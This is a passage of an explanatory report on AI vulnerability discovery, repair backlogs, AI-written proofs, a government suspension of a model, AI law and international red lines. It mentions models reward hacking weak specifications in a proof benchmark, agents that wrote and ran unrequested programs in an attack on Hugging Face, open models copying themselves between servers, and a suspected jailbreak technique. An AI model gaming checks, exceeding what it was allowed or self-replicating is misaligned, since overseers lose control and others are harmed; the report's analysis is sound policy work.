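| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about 3. At that repair rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The models had also flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, most of which nobody had checked.

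In the DARPA contest, the finalists repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. They could do so because the organisers accepted any patch that passed their tests. A real maintainer has to make sure a patch won't break other people's programs, and must fit this work around a job or family. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. When companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code, they patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers.

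### How far to trust the count

The security expert Bruce Schneier called it weird that Anthropic's May report showed so few repairs. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

Anthropic had said the number was low partly because most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The first reason has since weakened. By November, maintainers had had far more than 90 days to fix the flaws reported by May, but total repairs were still less than half the number of those reports.

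In late summer, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's totals with its more detailed public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed 421 repairs in its summary, while the ledger showed 202. Where both Claude and a maintainer had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Eighteen of the published flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about flaws, but anyone can check these comparisons.

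Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later lowered some of its totals because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. The outside firms that check its findings had reviewed 6,376 by November and still judged 94.2% of them to be real. This figure and Garrity's can both be right, because a flaw can be real without being serious. The programme has clearly found thousands of real flaws, but Claude's "high or critical" ratings probably overstate the danger by a good deal.

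### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the update, while an attacker who finds the same flaw must keep it secret for it to stay useful. Software makers also have their own source code, test systems and engineers, and an AI developer can give them early access to a new model. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and models that can write 17 times as many lines of code will also create new flaws for both sides to find.

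Timing may therefore matter more than skill. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they receive a new model, the maintainer takes 60 days to fix it, and users take another 30 to install the update. If attackers get an equally good model after 120 days, the defenders finish a month early. If the maintainer takes 200 days instead, attackers have 110 days to find and use the flaw. Mozilla is in the first case because it can fix hundreds of flaws in a single version and update its users automatically, while many volunteer maintainers with a long list of reports are in the second.

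Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually, because software makers will find flaws before they release a product, but it warns of danger while flaws are found quickly and repaired slowly. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed. That seems the right priority, since finding more flaws adds little protection while thousands of known ones remain unrepaired.

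A general ban on teaching models to code would take this tool away from defenders who obey it but not from attackers who ignore it. Cutting the internet connection would hurt defenders much less, because a model can search a downloaded copy of a program in a sealed sandbox and a person can send the report.

### Programs that come with a proof

Finding flaws one by one never shows that none are left, and a test shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Tegmark, who put "don't teach it to code" first on his list in 2023, now works on a way for AI to write programs that provably lack certain flaws. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its requirements on every permitted input, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

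Such proofs have long been rare because writing one takes people more work than writing the program. In theory, AI could do that work without anyone having to trust it, because a wrong proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check, and this asymmetry is central to Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested the idea, with Tegmark as the last of the 13 named researchers. They use "vericoding" for having AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Each task went as follows:

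1. The model received a specification, usually for a single function.
2. It wrote the function and the proof together.
3. A script looked for known ways of cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to accept a step without proof.
4. The proof checker either accepted the result or returned error messages, which went back to the model.
5. The model had five attempts in total on most tasks, and ten on the hardest set.

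The researchers used three languages designed for such proofs. Dafny and Verus (an extension of the widely used language Rust) find many routine steps of a proof automatically. Lean, which mathematicians also use, leaves more of these steps to the model.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
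| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The better-known figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are therefore what nine models achieved between them. They are also from 2025, so current models would probably do much better. In a related task, where the program already exists and only the proof needs completing, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

Most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code. If a shop's software had 20 functions and a model had an independent 82% chance of proving each, it would prove all of them about 2% of the time. However, the checker identifies the functions that failed, so the model can try those again. But functions in a real program depend on one another, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions failed more often. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses their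 benchmark and a newer one in which a model must complete and repair proofs in a larger existing codebase.

### What a wrong specification misses

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification for the shop's ratings function requires only a result between 1 and 5. A function that always returns 3 meets it, and the checker will accept the proof. A better specification would define the average exactly, but might cover only non-empty lists of ratings. The proof would then not apply to a new product with no ratings, which is the case that crashed the original program. If the rest of the shop's software has no proof of its own, it can still pass the function an empty list.

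Security flaws can hide in the same way. If the specification for the order page says that only logged-in customers may see orders, a program can satisfy it and still show one customer another's address. This happens when the specification's writer and the programmer both forget that customers should see only their own orders.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The models sometimes exploited the weak specifications with trivial programs, which is a form of reward hacking. The checker correctly accepted these proofs, but they only showed that the programs met flawed specifications.

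Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware and the software that turns a program into machine instructions. And a proof doesn't make a program harmless, since someone could specify a worm and prove that it spreads as intended.

### Whether proofs fit the old rule

Taken literally, the proposal breaks Tegmark's rule against teaching AI to code, because it needs a model that can write programs and prove things about them. He gave the rule because such a model could help design its successor. A proof that training software works correctly would, if anything, speed up that design work.

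The two are easier to reconcile if they are read as responses to different situations. In 2023, Tegmark was listing precautions that the industry had already abandoned. Once models can code, a developer can still decide which of their programs to run, and a proof is a better basis for that decision than a tired reviewer's judgment. Requiring proofs is also fairly compatible with the rule against an internet connection, because a model can write and check proofs in a sealed sandbox and pass only the accepted programs out.

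That arrangement protects people from faulty programs they asked for. It would not have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents wrote and ran programs that no one had requested. For proofs to help there, the sandbox would have to refuse to run any program without a proof, and somebody would have to specify which actions on a network are harmful. That is harder than specifying an average, which takes one line, because nobody knows how to write a complete definition of harm.

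### How long a lead lasts

A restriction on code applies only to the developers who adopt it. Open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about four months overall. On cyber tasks, estimates for two Chinese models put the lag at four to seven months, close to AISI's figure of four to six months for open-weight models in general.

A constant lag doesn't make restrictions pointless. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks of this length, compared with the leader:

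relative task length = 2^(−L/4.7)

A model four months behind the leading one can handle tasks 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks 36% as long. If the leading developer limits who can use its strongest model, most attackers have to use these weaker models for as long as the lag lasts. But a weaker model is enough for some attacks, since the models of early 2026 could already break into badly protected systems.

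Holding back a model is useful if software developers use the delay to repair flaws. Mozilla could repair hundreds of Firefox flaws within a month, so even a four-month delay would be valuable to it. The same delay would help a volunteer project with years of repairs waiting much less. This partly answers the old objection that holding back a model only gains time until someone less careful catches up.

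The lag might also depend on what the leading companies share. Developers of open-weight models learn from published research, and some train on answers from stronger models. If the leading companies restricted both, these developers might take longer to catch up. But they might find their own methods, in which case the restriction would only change which developers were ahead.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

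In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model, Claude Fable 5, out of use for more than two weeks. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, but with more safeguards so that the general public can use it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

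Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the model, or get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that the suspected technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen this technique reveal a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's evidence is not public, so this is only Anthropic's account.

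If Anthropic's description is right, the dispute was about a request that defenders make every day. Anthropic's solution was a new safeguard classifier. Free Press Journal reports that in more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique described in a report by Amazon and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

The government eased the restriction in stages. It first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the politics behind the reversal are unclear, including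 what role an alleged link to China and pressure from competitors played.

The suspension shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours if it runs on the developer's computers. The same order would not have disabled copies of an open-weight model. Export controls also restrict who may use a model without limiting what it can do, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could in principle have kept access.

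### Pressure on a company that acts alone

While Fable 5 was offline, paying customers went elsewhere, and The Next Web describes a competitive gap that widened daily. Anthropic had no choice, but a company that chose to withhold its best coding model would face the same loss for as long as it did so. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could deter investors.

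The pressure varies greatly between restrictions. A company that stopped its models from coding would lose a product on which one mid-sized customer was spending $856 per developer per month. Customers could quickly switch to a rival, whose model would still be available to attackers. The company would lose a lot, and it would reduce the risk only slightly unless it was so far ahead that no rival's model could do the same harm.

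Keeping models offline during training takes nothing away from customers directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted such limits in autumn 2026, though no law required it. Their example shows that developers can adopt a restriction despite competition when it has few drawbacks and prevents harm they would be blamed for. It doesn't show that the restraint will last, because both had just caused damage to other companies and faced public criticism.

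Vetted access lies between the two, since the developer can still sell the strongest version to some customers. A rival gains only the customers the developer turns away.

### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI regulate how developers manage risk and do not limit coding ability or network access as such. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not writing programs. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists cyber attacks and loss of control among the serious risks.

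California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Coding ability and internet access together create these risks, but the law lets developers decide how to prevent them. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027.

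A developer could comply with these laws by cutting its agents off from the internet, or by leaving them connected and monitoring them. This flexibility avoids the need to define "code ability", which a legal ban would require. The definition would be difficult because even a model that fills in a spreadsheet formula is writing a simple program. But the flexibility also lets a developer comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a company that already had a detailed safety framework.

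The order against Fable 5 was the closest thing so far to a direct legal limit. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from using frontier models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in statute, with clear and public technical grounds.

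### International red lines

Some researchers want governments to prohibit a few outcomes everywhere, which would remove the advantage of ignoring a restriction. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks on its own. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, asking governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

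These proposals prohibit the feared result and leave ordinary programming alone, so they would give up far less than a ban on code. The words "be able to" are a problem, because models that anyone can download can arguably already do what the proposals prohibit. In Palisade's experiments, small open-weight models copied themselves from server to server after a single instruction. People had approved the experiment but did not help with the copying. A rule against releasing a self-replicating agent would be easier to apply, because investigators could look for the copies and for the person who started them.

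Self-improvement is harder to define. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI approve the work that models do on their successors, so the Beijing wording would permit it even if the researchers contributed little else. A stricter rule could set a minimum share of the research that people must do, or require a pause for testing between generations of models. Inspectors could check a pause more easily, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But a laboratory could satisfy a rule about human involvement by having someone approve changes without reading them.
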